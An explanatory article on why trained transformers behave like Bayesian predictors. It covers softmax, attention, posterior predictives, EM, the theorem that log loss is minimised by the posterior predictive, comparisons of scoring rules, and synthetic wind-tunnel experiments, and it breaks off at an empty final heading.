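# Bayesian behaviour in transformers as a consequence of the training objective

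## What does it mean to call a transformer Bayesian?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. Most large language models are transformers. After training, their predictions are often much like those of a statistician who starts with several hypotheses about the source of the data and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into these networks. One proposed explanation is that the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, causes this behaviour. How well that explanation works depends a good deal on what "Bayesian" means, because researchers use the word for at least four different claims.

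### Predicting the next token

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", where a good model puts most of its probability on "sun".

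The network first computes one real number for each candidate, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since all candidates share the same denominator, raising one candidate's logit lowers the probabilities of the others.

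Training scores these forecasts with the cross-entropy loss, or log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the data. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 1 bit; if it gave it one in a hundred, the loss is 6.6 bits. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each such change is a training-time update. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

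### One attention head

A transformer turns tokens into logits through a stack of layers. Each position in the sequence has a vector, or list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one position to another, and a small feed-forward network, called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position separately.

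A single attention head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, passes the scores through a softmax, and averages the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

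Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores on a steady scale as that number grows. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that position $j$ has in the average for position $i$. The query and keys determine these weights, and the values are the vectors being averaged. Models run many attention heads in parallel. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 in every layer.

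A transformer therefore applies softmax over candidate tokens at the output and over positions inside every attention head. One of the main disputes is whether both uses of softmax should be given the same probabilistic interpretation.

### Bayes' rule and the posterior predictive

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. A fair coin lands heads half of the time and a weighted coin 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin without showing which kind it is, tosses it three times and gets three heads. The kind of coin is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helped to generate the data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ about it once the data $D$ are in:

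$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, here one half for each kind. $P(D \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. It is 0.8³ = 0.512 for the weighted coin and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the fair one. The left-hand side is the posterior, which for the weighted coin is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 0.80. Updating after each toss gives the same answer, with the posterior after one toss serving as the prior for the next.

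To forecast the fourth toss, a Bayesian averages the forecasts under the two hypotheses, weighting each by that hypothesis's posterior probability: 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5 ≈ 0.74. This average is the posterior predictive.

Averaging matters most when an unlikely hypothesis makes a forecast that differs sharply from the others. Chedid gives an example in which the favoured hypothesis has a posterior of 0.95 and assigns a token zero probability, while its rival assigns that token a probability of 0.8. The average is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. A forecaster who used only the favoured hypothesis would assign the token zero probability and incur an infinite log loss if it appeared.

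### Mixtures, responsibilities and EM

The bag of coins is a small mixture model: each data point comes from one of several components, and nobody observes which. The posterior probability that component $j$ produced data point $x_i$ is the responsibility of $j$ for that point. If all components are equally common, then

$$r_{ij} = \frac{p(x_i \mid \theta_j)}{\sum_k p(x_i \mid \theta_k)}$$

where $\theta_j$ stands for the parameters of component $j$. Take two bell curves of unit width, one centred on 0 and the other on 4. For a data point at 1 the responsibilities are 0.98 and 0.02. For a point at 2 they are one half each.

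The parameters were known in advance in the coin example, but usually they have to be estimated. This is circular, because computing the responsibilities requires the parameters, and fitting the parameters requires some idea of which points belong to which component. Expectation-maximization (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin introduced in 1977, alternates between two steps until the estimates barely change. The E-step holds the components fixed and computes the responsibilities. The M-step refits each component using the responsibilities as weights, so the new centre of bell curve $j$ is the weighted average $\sum_i r_{ij} x_i / \sum_i r_{ij}$.

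EM is only partly Bayesian. As Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, it gives each component a probability of having produced a data point, but it ends with a single best setting of the parameters rather than a distribution over them.

Mixture models and neural networks share a formula. If the likelihood of component $j$ is $e^{-d_j}$, where $d_j$ measures the distance between the component and the data point, then the component's responsibility is $e^{-d_j} / \sum_k e^{-d_k}$, which is the softmax of the negative distances. The logarithm of the denominator, $\log \sum_k e^{-d_k}$, is called the log-sum-exp, and it measures how well the mixture as a whole accounts for the point. The same term appears in the cross-entropy loss, which for a correct token $y$ equals $-z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$.

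The fact that a transformer's softmax output has the form of a posterior is little evidence that the model is Bayesian, because softmax gives any list of numbers that form, whether or not they have anything to do with likelihoods. Chedid makes a similar point about attention. Its weighted average of values looks like Bayesian averaging over hypotheses, but this resemblance does not make the attention weights posterior probabilities.

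### Four claims under one word

Imagine a transformer trained on a very large number of toss sequences, each from a coin freshly drawn from the bag. Someone who calls this network Bayesian might mean any of the following:

- (a) Its outputs match the posterior predictive over latent task variables. After three heads it gives heads a probability of 0.74.
- (b) Its internal activations encode beliefs and update them. Somewhere inside, the network represents the 0.80.
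- (c) The weight updates that produced it were weighted by responsibilities, as in the M-step of EM.
- (d) Training drew its weights, at least approximately, from a posterior distribution over all possible weights.

The dispute concerns (a) to (c), and (d) can be set aside, since neither side's argument relies on it.

Claim (a) treats the network as a function from inputs to outputs. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, explicitly adopt this claim and disclaim any posterior over network weights. They test it on artificial tasks with a known exact posterior, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. A somewhat stronger wording is also common. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) follows a line of work that describes next-token predictions as arising from a posterior over latent task structure, updated by the context. This is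 stronger than saying that the predictions match the posterior predictive, because a lookup table of the right probabilities would match it exactly without containing a posterior.

That gap is the business of claim (b), and the coins are a poor place to test it. The correct forecast for heads is always 0.5 plus 0.3 times the belief in the weighted coin, so anyone who can read the forecast off the activations can read off the belief as well. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found a way to separate the two. Their data came from hidden Markov models, processes that move between unobserved states with fixed probabilities and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the process can keep a belief state $\eta$, a list with one probability for each hidden state, and update it on seeing a token $x$:

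$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another, and the denominator rescales the result to sum to one, so the update is Bayes' rule for a latent variable that changes over time.

One process that Shai and colleagues studied has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast of the next token. They fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers together to the correct beliefs, then measured the distances between the recovered points. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variance in these distances (R² = 0.95), compared with 31% for distances between next-token forecasts. The network had kept distinctions that didn't affect the forecast of the next token but did matter for later ones.

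Researchers might be able to read a belief off a transformer's activations even if the network doesn't use it. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested for this with transformers trained on sequences from two automata that respond to each other. A linear map recovered the correct beliefs about each automaton from the activations with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one automaton with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The network's forecast moved about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. This is good evidence that the network uses the beliefs it encodes, at least for this pair of automata. The same intervention did not steer forecasts effectively for some other processes they tried.

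The evidence for (b) also depends on which activations are examined. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines a process whose correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted. The final-layer activations match that fractal, but the activations between the attention step and the MLP form a markedly different one. So (b) is better supported as a claim about the network's final-layer activations than as a claim that every intermediate step is a standard Bayesian update.

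Claim (c) is about a different process, the correction that gradient descent makes to the network after an example. Each component is supposed to receive a share of that correction in proportion to its responsibility. In the loss, the components are the possible next tokens, heads and tails, and inside an attention head they are positions in the sequence. In neither case are they the two kinds of coin. After three heads, the responsibility that the loss assigns to "heads" is the network's forecast, 0.74, while the posterior for the weighted coin is 0.80. These numbers are easy to confuse because both have the form of a posterior probability, but the first is the probability that the next toss is heads and the second is the probability that the coin is weighted.

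### The thesis and its rivals

Alan Oursland (2025) makes the boldest version of the argument from the loss in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*. He writes that the Bayesian structure Agarwal, Dalal and Misra measured is "forced by the geometry of the loss" rather than emergent. By geometry he means the log-sum-exp form, for which the gradient with respect to each distance equals the corresponding responsibility, up to sign.

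Oursland contrasts this with three other kinds of explanation. Some people appeal to scale, as if enough parameters and data somehow produced statistical structure. Others attribute the behaviour to accidents of architecture, such as the choice of softmax normalisation. Still others loosely compare attention to soft clustering without deriving the connection.

The distinction between objective and architecture is less clear than it sounds. Oursland's result requires exponentials and normalisation, and softmax supplies both. The softmax at the output can naturally be counted as part of the loss, but the softmax inside an attention head is an architectural choice by any ordinary standard. Agarwal and colleagues also reject scale alone as the explanation, but they attribute much of transformers' success to the architecture, which they think supplies every basic operation that inference requires.

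Oursland narrowed the claim in a July 2026 revision of the paper. The original abstract described the Bayesian structure of trained transformers as a necessary consequence of the objective, whereas the revised conclusion describes the responsibility-weighted gradients that way. Of the four claims, the revised thesis asserts (c) directly but needs outside support to reach (a).

### In-context inference and training-time updates

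The reason for the retreat is the distinction between in-context inference and training-time updates, which the word "Bayesian" tends to blur. In-context inference is what a trained network computes as it reads a sequence, with its weights fixed. If claim (b) is true of the coin network, its belief in the weighted coin rises from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.72 and 0.80 over three heads, then returns to 0.50 when the next sequence begins. A training-time update changes the weights, so it affects every later sequence.

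A proof about the training updates does not by itself prove what the finished network does with a sequence. The formula for the gradient is algebra, so it holds at the first step of training, when the forecasts are close to random, and even in a network that never learns to forecast properly. Conversely, an engineer could in principle set a network's weights by hand so that it tracked the coins perfectly, without any gradient descent. Shai and colleagues make a similar distinction between learning the hidden structure of a process and inferring, in context, which state the process is in.

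Both parties now accept this. Oursland writes in the revision that the gradient result concerns changes to parameters during training, and that explaining how a frozen transformer updates beliefs in context is "their contribution, not ours". In their revised paper, Agarwal and colleagues place the gradient analysis at the level of EM and gradient descent, which produce a single setting of the weights, and place the Bayesian updating in the representations those weights support. The two levels are connected because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's forecast is the posterior predictive, so training leads to that forecast if it runs to completion.

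## Why does the training loss favour the Bayesian predictor?

The proof that the posterior predictive minimises cross-entropy loss takes a few lines and uses no facts about transformers. The result is therefore very general, but also limited in how much it can explain.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose every training sequence comes from its own task. Nature draws the task's parameters $\theta$ from a prior $\pi(\theta)$, then draws tokens from the source that $\theta$ describes. For a coin, $\theta$ is the probability of heads. A predictor $q$ sees the tokens so far, the context $c$, and gives each possible next token $y$ a probability $q(y \mid c)$. It never sees $\theta$. Its expected loss over all tasks is

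$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(c,y) \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta)}\big[-\log q(y \mid c)\big]$$

The theorem, which Agarwal and colleagues state in nearly this form, is that the posterior predictive minimises $L$:

$$q^*(y \mid c) = \int p(y \mid c, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid c)\, d\theta$$

To prove it, fix a context $c$. Many different tasks could have produced $c$, and among the sequences that begin with it, the share that came from each $\theta$ is the posterior $p(\theta \mid c)$. The next token in those sequences therefore has the distribution $q^*(\cdot \mid c)$. The expected loss of $q$ after $c$ is

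$$-\sum_y q^*(y \mid c) \log q(y \mid c) = H(q^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^* \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, $H(q^*) = -\sum_y q^* \log q^*$, is the entropy of the correct forecast, and $q$ has no effect on it. The second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^* \| q) = \sum_y q^* \log (q^*/q)$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $q^*$. It is never negative. Because $\log x \le x - 1$,

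$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^* \,\|\, q) = \sum_y q^* \log \frac{q}{q^*} \le \sum_y q^* \left(\frac{q}{q^*} - 1\right) \le 0$$

with equality only if $q = q^*$. So $q^*$ is the best forecast in every context that can occur, and averaging over contexts gives

$$L(q) - L(q^*) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid c))\big]$$

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) and *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) both build on this identity. The identity is more useful than the theorem alone because it converts loss into distance from the posterior predictive. If further training lowers a network's expected loss by 0.01 bits per token, its forecasts have moved 0.01 bits closer to the posterior predictive on average.

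The training data contain no posteriors or labels for $\theta$. The averaging over hypotheses arises because the data include sequences from different tasks that share the same opening tokens, and the network has to give one forecast for all of them.

### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability. After one head, the posterior probability that this probability is 0.8 is also 0.8, and the Bayesian forecast of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two heads, the posterior rises to 0.94 and the forecast to about 0.765.

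Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 sequences, 500 come from each coin. About 400 from the first coin and 100 from the second begin with a head. Of those 500 sequences, about 320 + 20 = 340, or 68%, continue with another head. A network that matched the frequencies in its training data would predict a second head with probability 0.68, whether or not it represented two coins.

Now consider a predictor that picks the more probable coin after one head and forecasts 0.8. Its expected loss on the next toss is

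$$0.68 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.8} + 0.32 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.2} \approx 0.962 \text{ bits}$$

The Bayesian forecast has an expected loss of 0.904 bits. The overconfident predictor's expected loss is about 0.058 bits higher, which is the KL divergence between the two forecasts. A predictor given the coin's identity would have an expected loss of only 0.722 bits. The Bayesian predictor's loss is 0.182 bits higher than that, and this difference is its regret, which more tosses can remove but more training can't.

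The optimum also depends on the prior. If the biases in training are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best forecast after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. This is 0.667 after one head and 0.75 after two, close to the earlier figures. After ten heads in a row it is 0.917, whereas the two-coin forecast has levelled off at 0.8. Feder and Urbanke trained a small transformer on each prior, and the two networks' losses differed by almost exactly the amount the two Bayesian formulas imply.

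### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares all possible predictors under the exact expected loss. A transformer can represent only a limited class of predictors, and it is trained on finite data with an imperfect optimiser. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore split the excess loss on the training distribution into approximation, estimation and optimisation error. They treat a change of distribution at test time as a separate problem.

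Real training minimises the average loss over a finite sample, not the population loss. If a long context occurs only once in the sample, the loss on that sample is lowest for a network that gives probability one to the token that followed. Such a network has memorised the sample, and its forecasts for new sequences are badly wrong. Training on fresh data fixes this fairly reliably. Hülskamp and colleagues studied prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on artificial datasets to make predictions about a new dataset in a single pass. Their estimation error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number $M$ of training datasets, with fitted exponents between 0.86 and 1.14.

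Minimising the loss leads to Bayesian prediction only if the model class is rich enough to closely approximate it. Under the two-coin prior, a network that can see only the last toss minimises its loss by forecasting a 0.68 probability of heads after every head, however many heads came before. This predictor has the smallest average KL divergence from the posterior predictive of any in its class, but it is hardly doing Bayesian updating. Feder and Urbanke point out that even predicting coin tosses requires memory that grows with the sequence, since the forecast depends on the counts of heads and tails. They relate this to older work on predictors with a fixed number of internal states, whose regret disappears only as that number is increased.

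**Successful optimisation.** The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the minimum. Hülskamp and colleagues looked for signs of this by training four copies of a network on separate data. As $M$ grew, the estimation error dropped by a factor of 30 to 50. But on real datasets, the rate at which two copies chose different answers levelled off beyond about 10,000 training datasets, going from 9.1% to 7.6% in one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% in another. Some of this could come from real data falling outside the training prior, but artificial test data showed the same pattern. They attribute the remaining disagreements to inputs that are rare under the prior. This is plausible and follows from the identity above, which weights each context by how often it occurs, so a poor forecast in a rare context adds almost nothing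 to the loss.

The Bayesian predictor's optimality depends on the test data coming from the training distribution. Suppose the two-coin predictor, whose prior allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, is given tosses of a fair coin. Any excess of heads moves its forecast towards 0.8, and any excess of tails moves it towards 0.2. For most of a long sequence the forecast will be near one or the other, and its loss will be about 0.32 bits per toss higher than that of a forecast of 0.5. The predictor still applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but the rule no longer gives the best forecast because the prior excludes the true bias.

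Feder and Urbanke produced the same kind of failure in a transformer. They trained it on sequences in which each token stood for a pair of values from two independent processes, then scrambled the token labels at test time. In one setting, they calculated in advance that the Bayesian predictor would be left with a regret of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor had a regret of 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. So a network can closely resemble the Bayesian predictor outside its training distribution and forecast badly as a result. The theorem doesn't guarantee this resemblance, because the loss doesn't constrain the network's forecasts in contexts that never occur in training.

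Two results limit the harm when the training and test distributions differ. Wakayama and Suzuki bound how much a network's distance from the Bayesian answer can change when the input distribution shifts, and the bound is proportional to the size of the shift. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, show that a well-chosen training prior can make an exact match unnecessary. In their problem, each observation is a count with its own unknown rate, the rates come from an unknown distribution, and the task is to estimate the rates. They construct a simple training prior under which the Bayesian estimator's regret shrinks almost as fast as possible, roughly as $1/n$ for $n$ observations, whatever the true distribution of rates within a fixed range. This happens because the posterior concentrates around the true distribution as evidence accumulates. Similarly, in the coin example,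 the predictor with the evenly spread prior settles on 0.5 when the coin is fair. Their theorem covers the exact Bayesian estimator under squared error, and they assume that a transformer comes close to it.

### Would another loss do as well?

The loss determines whether the optimum is a full Bayesian forecast. In the standard cases listed in *Bayesian Field Theory*, the optimal prediction is the whole predictive distribution under log loss, its mean under squared error, its median under absolute error, and its most probable value under 0–1 loss, which scores an answer only as right or wrong. All four depend on the posterior, so each is Bayesian in a sense, but most discard information about uncertainty.

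A number equally likely to be near 0 or near 10 has a mean of 5, as does a number certain to be near 5. A network trained on squared error should therefore output 5 in both cases.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Log loss is strictly proper, and so are the Brier and spherical scores. The Brier score is the squared distance between the vector of forecast probabilities and a vector with a one for the outcome and zeros elsewhere. The spherical score is the probability given to the outcome divided by the Euclidean length of the whole probability vector. The table below compares losses for the two-coin problem after a single head, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The loss values are on different scales, so only the zeros and the middle column can be compared directly.

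| Loss | Best forecast | Expected cost of forecasting 0.8 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.68 | 0.058 bits |
| Brier score | 0.68 | 0.029 |
| Spherical score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Squared error | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy | anything above 0.5 | 0 |

Squared error favours the correct probability here only because the mean minimises expected squared error, and the mean of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of 1. Accuracy gives forecasts of 0.51, 0.68 and 0.99 the same score, because all three count as predicting 1.

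Oursland's argument, the strongest version of the argument from the loss, credits the log-sum-exp form of cross-entropy, which gives gradients equal to responsibilities. The Brier score has the same optimum without that property, so the property isn't needed to explain why a network's outputs match the posterior predictive. The relevant feature is that the loss is strictly proper, which is true of log loss and many others.

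Log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the token that appeared, and Bernardo proved in 1979 that it is essentially the only proper rule with this property. It also penalises some errors much more severely than the Brier and spherical scores do. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with 100 possible labels, where the correct forecast gives 0.901 to one label and 0.001 to each of the others. If a forecaster instead gives the first label probability one, the expected log score is infinitely bad, but the expected Brier score falls only from 0.8119 to 0.8020, and the expected spherical score from 0.9011 to 0.9010. All three rules rank the correct forecast best, but once a network is close to that forecast, getting closer improves its spherical score very little.

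Researchers may also choose a loss for convenience. The transformers in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) have no MLP, and the correct forecast in their task is a weighted average of probability vectors, which attention can produce directly. An output softmax would distort that average unless another layer first took logarithms. The experiments therefore use squared error on the probabilities, which the true predictive distribution also minimises.

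### Experiments that swap the loss

The most direct test of the causal claim would be to train one architecture on one task with a known posterior, changing only the loss. If a network trained on the Brier score also forecast 0.68 after one head, while one trained on absolute error moved towards 1, the optimum of the loss would explain the Bayesian behaviour. If only the network trained on log loss came close to 0.68, the gradients of log loss would presumably matter as well.

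No such experiment seems to have been published, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. Shao and colleagues came closest when they trained the same transformers from scratch on translation and summarisation with the log, Brier and spherical scores. The models trained with log loss learned fastest and ended best on all three datasets, and those trained with the Brier score came last. The researchers suggest that this is because log loss has larger gradients early in training and because they used training settings that earlier work had chosen for log loss. The second reason makes the ranking hard to interpret.

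They also switched the loss late in training, keeping the total number of steps the same. On English-to-German translation, switching from log loss to the Brier score raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.61 to 28.01, and switching to the spherical score raised it to 28.07. The networks' log scores became markedly worse. Switching to either rule would not have improved a network already at the shared optimum, so these networks had stopped some way short of it.

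This is good evidence that losses with the same optimum can lead to different networks in practice. But it doesn't indicate which loss makes a network more Bayesian, because BLEU measures the quality of the output text and nobody knows the correct posterior for translation.

Networks trained on other losses provide some indirect support. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use squared error throughout, and their trained GPT-2-style transformer closely follows the posterior mean, as expected in theory for that loss. But their regression problems differ from the token prediction tasks in other work by much more than the loss, so comparing the two can't isolate the loss's effect.

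### From the theorem to transformers

The underlying statistical idea is decades old. Brier proposed his score for weather forecasts in 1950, and Good discussed the logarithmic score in 1952. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with memory and argued that a network trained across many tasks learns to store in its memory the statistics that a Bayesian predictor would need.

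Two papers from 2022 connected Bayesian prediction to transformers. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and colleagues modelled a language model's training text as a mixture of hidden concepts and treated a prompt as evidence about which concept generated it. Their guarantees apply to text from a hidden Markov construction, in the limit of long prompts. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller and colleagues chose a prior and trained transformers to approximate Bayesian prediction under it, which produced the first prior-data fitted networks. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) describes the procedure: draw latent variables from the prior, generate a dataset from them, hide some of the examples, and train the network to predict the hidden examples using cross-entropy loss. The network approximates the posterior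 predictive distribution without producing a posterior over the latent variables.

The total log loss on a sequence is also the number of bits a compression program would need to encode it using the network's forecasts. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses this to argue that next-token training already favours methods of learning that fit the context with simple models.

This does not show that a transformer can compute the posterior predictive, or that training will find the right weights. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) addresses the first question with an explicit construction for Gaussian process regression, in which the prior is over smooth functions and the posterior predictive is a normal distribution. Finding its mean and variance requires solving systems of linear equations. Each attention layer performs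 one step of an iterative solver, so the error in both shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. An MLP then converts the mean and variance into probabilities for a set of bins. Kang and colleagues chose these weights by hand. Their evidence that trained networks behave similarly comes from simulations, in which the forecasts improved with more layers and finer bins.

Wakayama and Suzuki address the second question, for a simplified transformer. They bound the expected squared distance between the trained network's answer and the posterior mean. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

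$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of training prompts, $p$ the number of examples in each, $m$ the number of features the network computes, $d$ the dimension of one example and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the Bayesian answer. More features reduce the first term, the approximation error, but increase the second, the cost of learning from finite data. As a check, they fitted a curve of this form to the measured gaps of GPT-2-style networks. It explained 91% of the variance, while curves using only $N$ or only $p$ explained 3% or less.

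The transformer in that theorem gives every example the same attention weight, so the weights carry no information about which hypothesis is more probable. The network can still approach the Bayesian answer because a separate feed-forward part works from the averaged features. This works because the order of the examples doesn't matter in these tasks. The theorem still shows that a network's outputs can be Bayesian without its attention weights being posterior probabilities.

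The bound also assumes that training has fully minimised the loss on the sample, so it does not establish the optimisation premise. Proofs that gradient descent reaches this minimum are rarer. Feder and Urbanke cite one by Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), for learning hidden causal structure in a simplified prediction problem. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Wakayama and Suzuki prove such a result for an ordinary transformer trained on log loss.

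### Is the theorem trivial?

The theorem holds for every architecture and does not specify a mechanism. Any predictor with nearly minimal log loss must be close to the posterior predictive, so a sceptic can object that "the loss makes transformers Bayesian" may mean little more than "transformers predict well". Agarwal and colleagues also call the result architecture-agnostic, and they leave it to experiments to show which networks can represent or learn the optimum.

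The coin shows how little the theorem implies about mechanism. With $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the two-coin forecast simplifies to

$$0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1 + 4^{-(h-t)}}$$

A network could subtract the number of tails from the number of heads and apply an S-shaped curve to the result. One could describe this as counting or as computing the posterior and averaging over hypotheses, since both describe the same function. Feder and Urbanke also note that matching losses do not establish that a network computes a posterior. The theorem therefore supports the claim that outputs match the posterior predictive, but does not establish what the activations encode.

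I think the objection is right about mechanism but goes too far in calling the result empty.

The theorem lets us calculate values before training a network, such as 0.68 after one head or a residual regret of 2.237 bits on scrambled labels, and a trained network can fail to match them. It also helps locate the causes of differences between architectures. In several experiments, two architectures train on the same data with the same loss but only one approaches the optimum, so the objective cannot explain the difference.

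The objection is stronger for ordinary text. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) includes among the theorem's assumptions a well-defined prior over tasks and a model class rich enough to approximate the optimum. Nobody can write down such a prior for the documents on the internet. Without one, the theorem establishes only that the best forecast is the true conditional probability of the next token, and researchers have no independently calculated posterior predictive to compare with the network's output.

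## How closely do trained transformers match the Bayesian predictor?

Researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian forecast, called the posterior predictive, for data they generate themselves, but not for ordinary text. On synthetic data, small transformers often come within a hundredth of a bit per token of the exact forecast. They need more layers and more training when the structure of the data is hidden, and their predictions can deviate from the Bayesian forecast on sequences unlike those in training.

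### Learning a random pairing

In the simplest of their wind tunnels, Agarwal and colleagues generate a random bijection for each training sequence, pairing 20 inputs with 20 outputs so that no two inputs share an output. The sequence reveals one pair at a time, and the network has to predict each output before it appears.

Finding the exact posterior takes only counting. There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible pairings, all equally probable at the start. After $k-1$ pairs, $(21-k)!$ of them still fit the evidence, and $(20-k)!$ of those give the next input any particular unused output. Each unused output therefore has probability

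$$\frac{(20-k)!}{(21-k)!} = \frac{1}{21-k}$$

and each used output has probability zero. The entropy of this forecast is $\log_2(21-k)$ bits. It starts at 4.32 bits and falls to 4.25 after one pair, a drop of only 0.07 bits. The drops grow as the outputs run out, and going from three unused outputs to two lowers the entropy by 0.58 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues mistakenly describe the entropy curve as falling by one bit with every pair. Only the step from two unused outputs to one lowers the entropy by a full bit, and their sequences end before that step. Their formula for the entropy is correct, so the mistake doesn't affect the results.

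Their network had six layers and 2.67 million parameters. They measured its entropy error, the average absolute difference in entropy between its forecast and the exact Bayesian one. The error was 0.003 bits on 2,000 new pairings, though a comparison of architectures in the same paper lists 0.007. Both errors are small relative to the correct entropy, which averages 3.2 bits over the 19 predictions.

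The network's error of 0.003 bits is roughly ten thousand times larger than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, so rounding changes the entropy by less than a millionth of a bit. The researchers' claim that the network's error is smaller than rounding noise therefore overstates how close the match is.

Their argument against memorisation holds up better, although one of its numbers is wrong. They write that training used only 10⁵ samples, but 150,000 training steps with 64 new sequences each make 9.6 million. Even with that many, the chance that any full pairing came up twice is about 1 in 50,000. The network could have memorised its first three forecasts, since only about 2.6 million different contexts can precede the third output. About 800 million can precede the fourth, so from there on nearly every context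 was new.

### Hidden states and regression

A harder task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence comes from a newly drawn process and opens with a ten-token header that encodes the process's probabilities. Because the header gives these probabilities, the network only has to infer the current hidden state. The exact predictor does this by applying Bayes' rule after every symbol.

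A nine-layer transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on sequences of 20 observations, had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length. The error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 observations and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50.

The smallest of these figures depends heavily on the set-up. Agarwal and colleagues used another transformer of almost the same size to compare architectures, and its error was 0.049 bits, about 650 times larger. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because five training runs from different random starting points gave nearly identical error curves.

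The paper is also inconsistent about what the network had to predict. In one passage it is the next symbol, and in another it is the current hidden state. The difference matters because training on hidden-state labels would teach the network the posterior over states directly, whereas a network trained only on symbols would have to develop that posterior on its own, as the networks of Shai and colleagues did.

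Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of the error beyond 20 observations as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive rule that works at any position. It is some evidence, but a simpler rule could produce much the same result. When transition probabilities are drawn at random, as they are here, the current state usually depends very little on anything more than about ten steps back. A network that used only recent symbols would therefore also do well at position 50.

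In the regression task, each output is a weighted sum of three input numbers plus noise, and the unknown weights are a continuous latent variable. After six examples, the network forecasts the output for a new input by assigning probabilities to 41 bins. A transformer with 857,000 parameters reached a KL divergence of 0.034 nats (about 0.05 bits) from the exact Bayesian forecast. This match is looser than on the pairing task but still fairly good.

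### Matching the entropy is not enough

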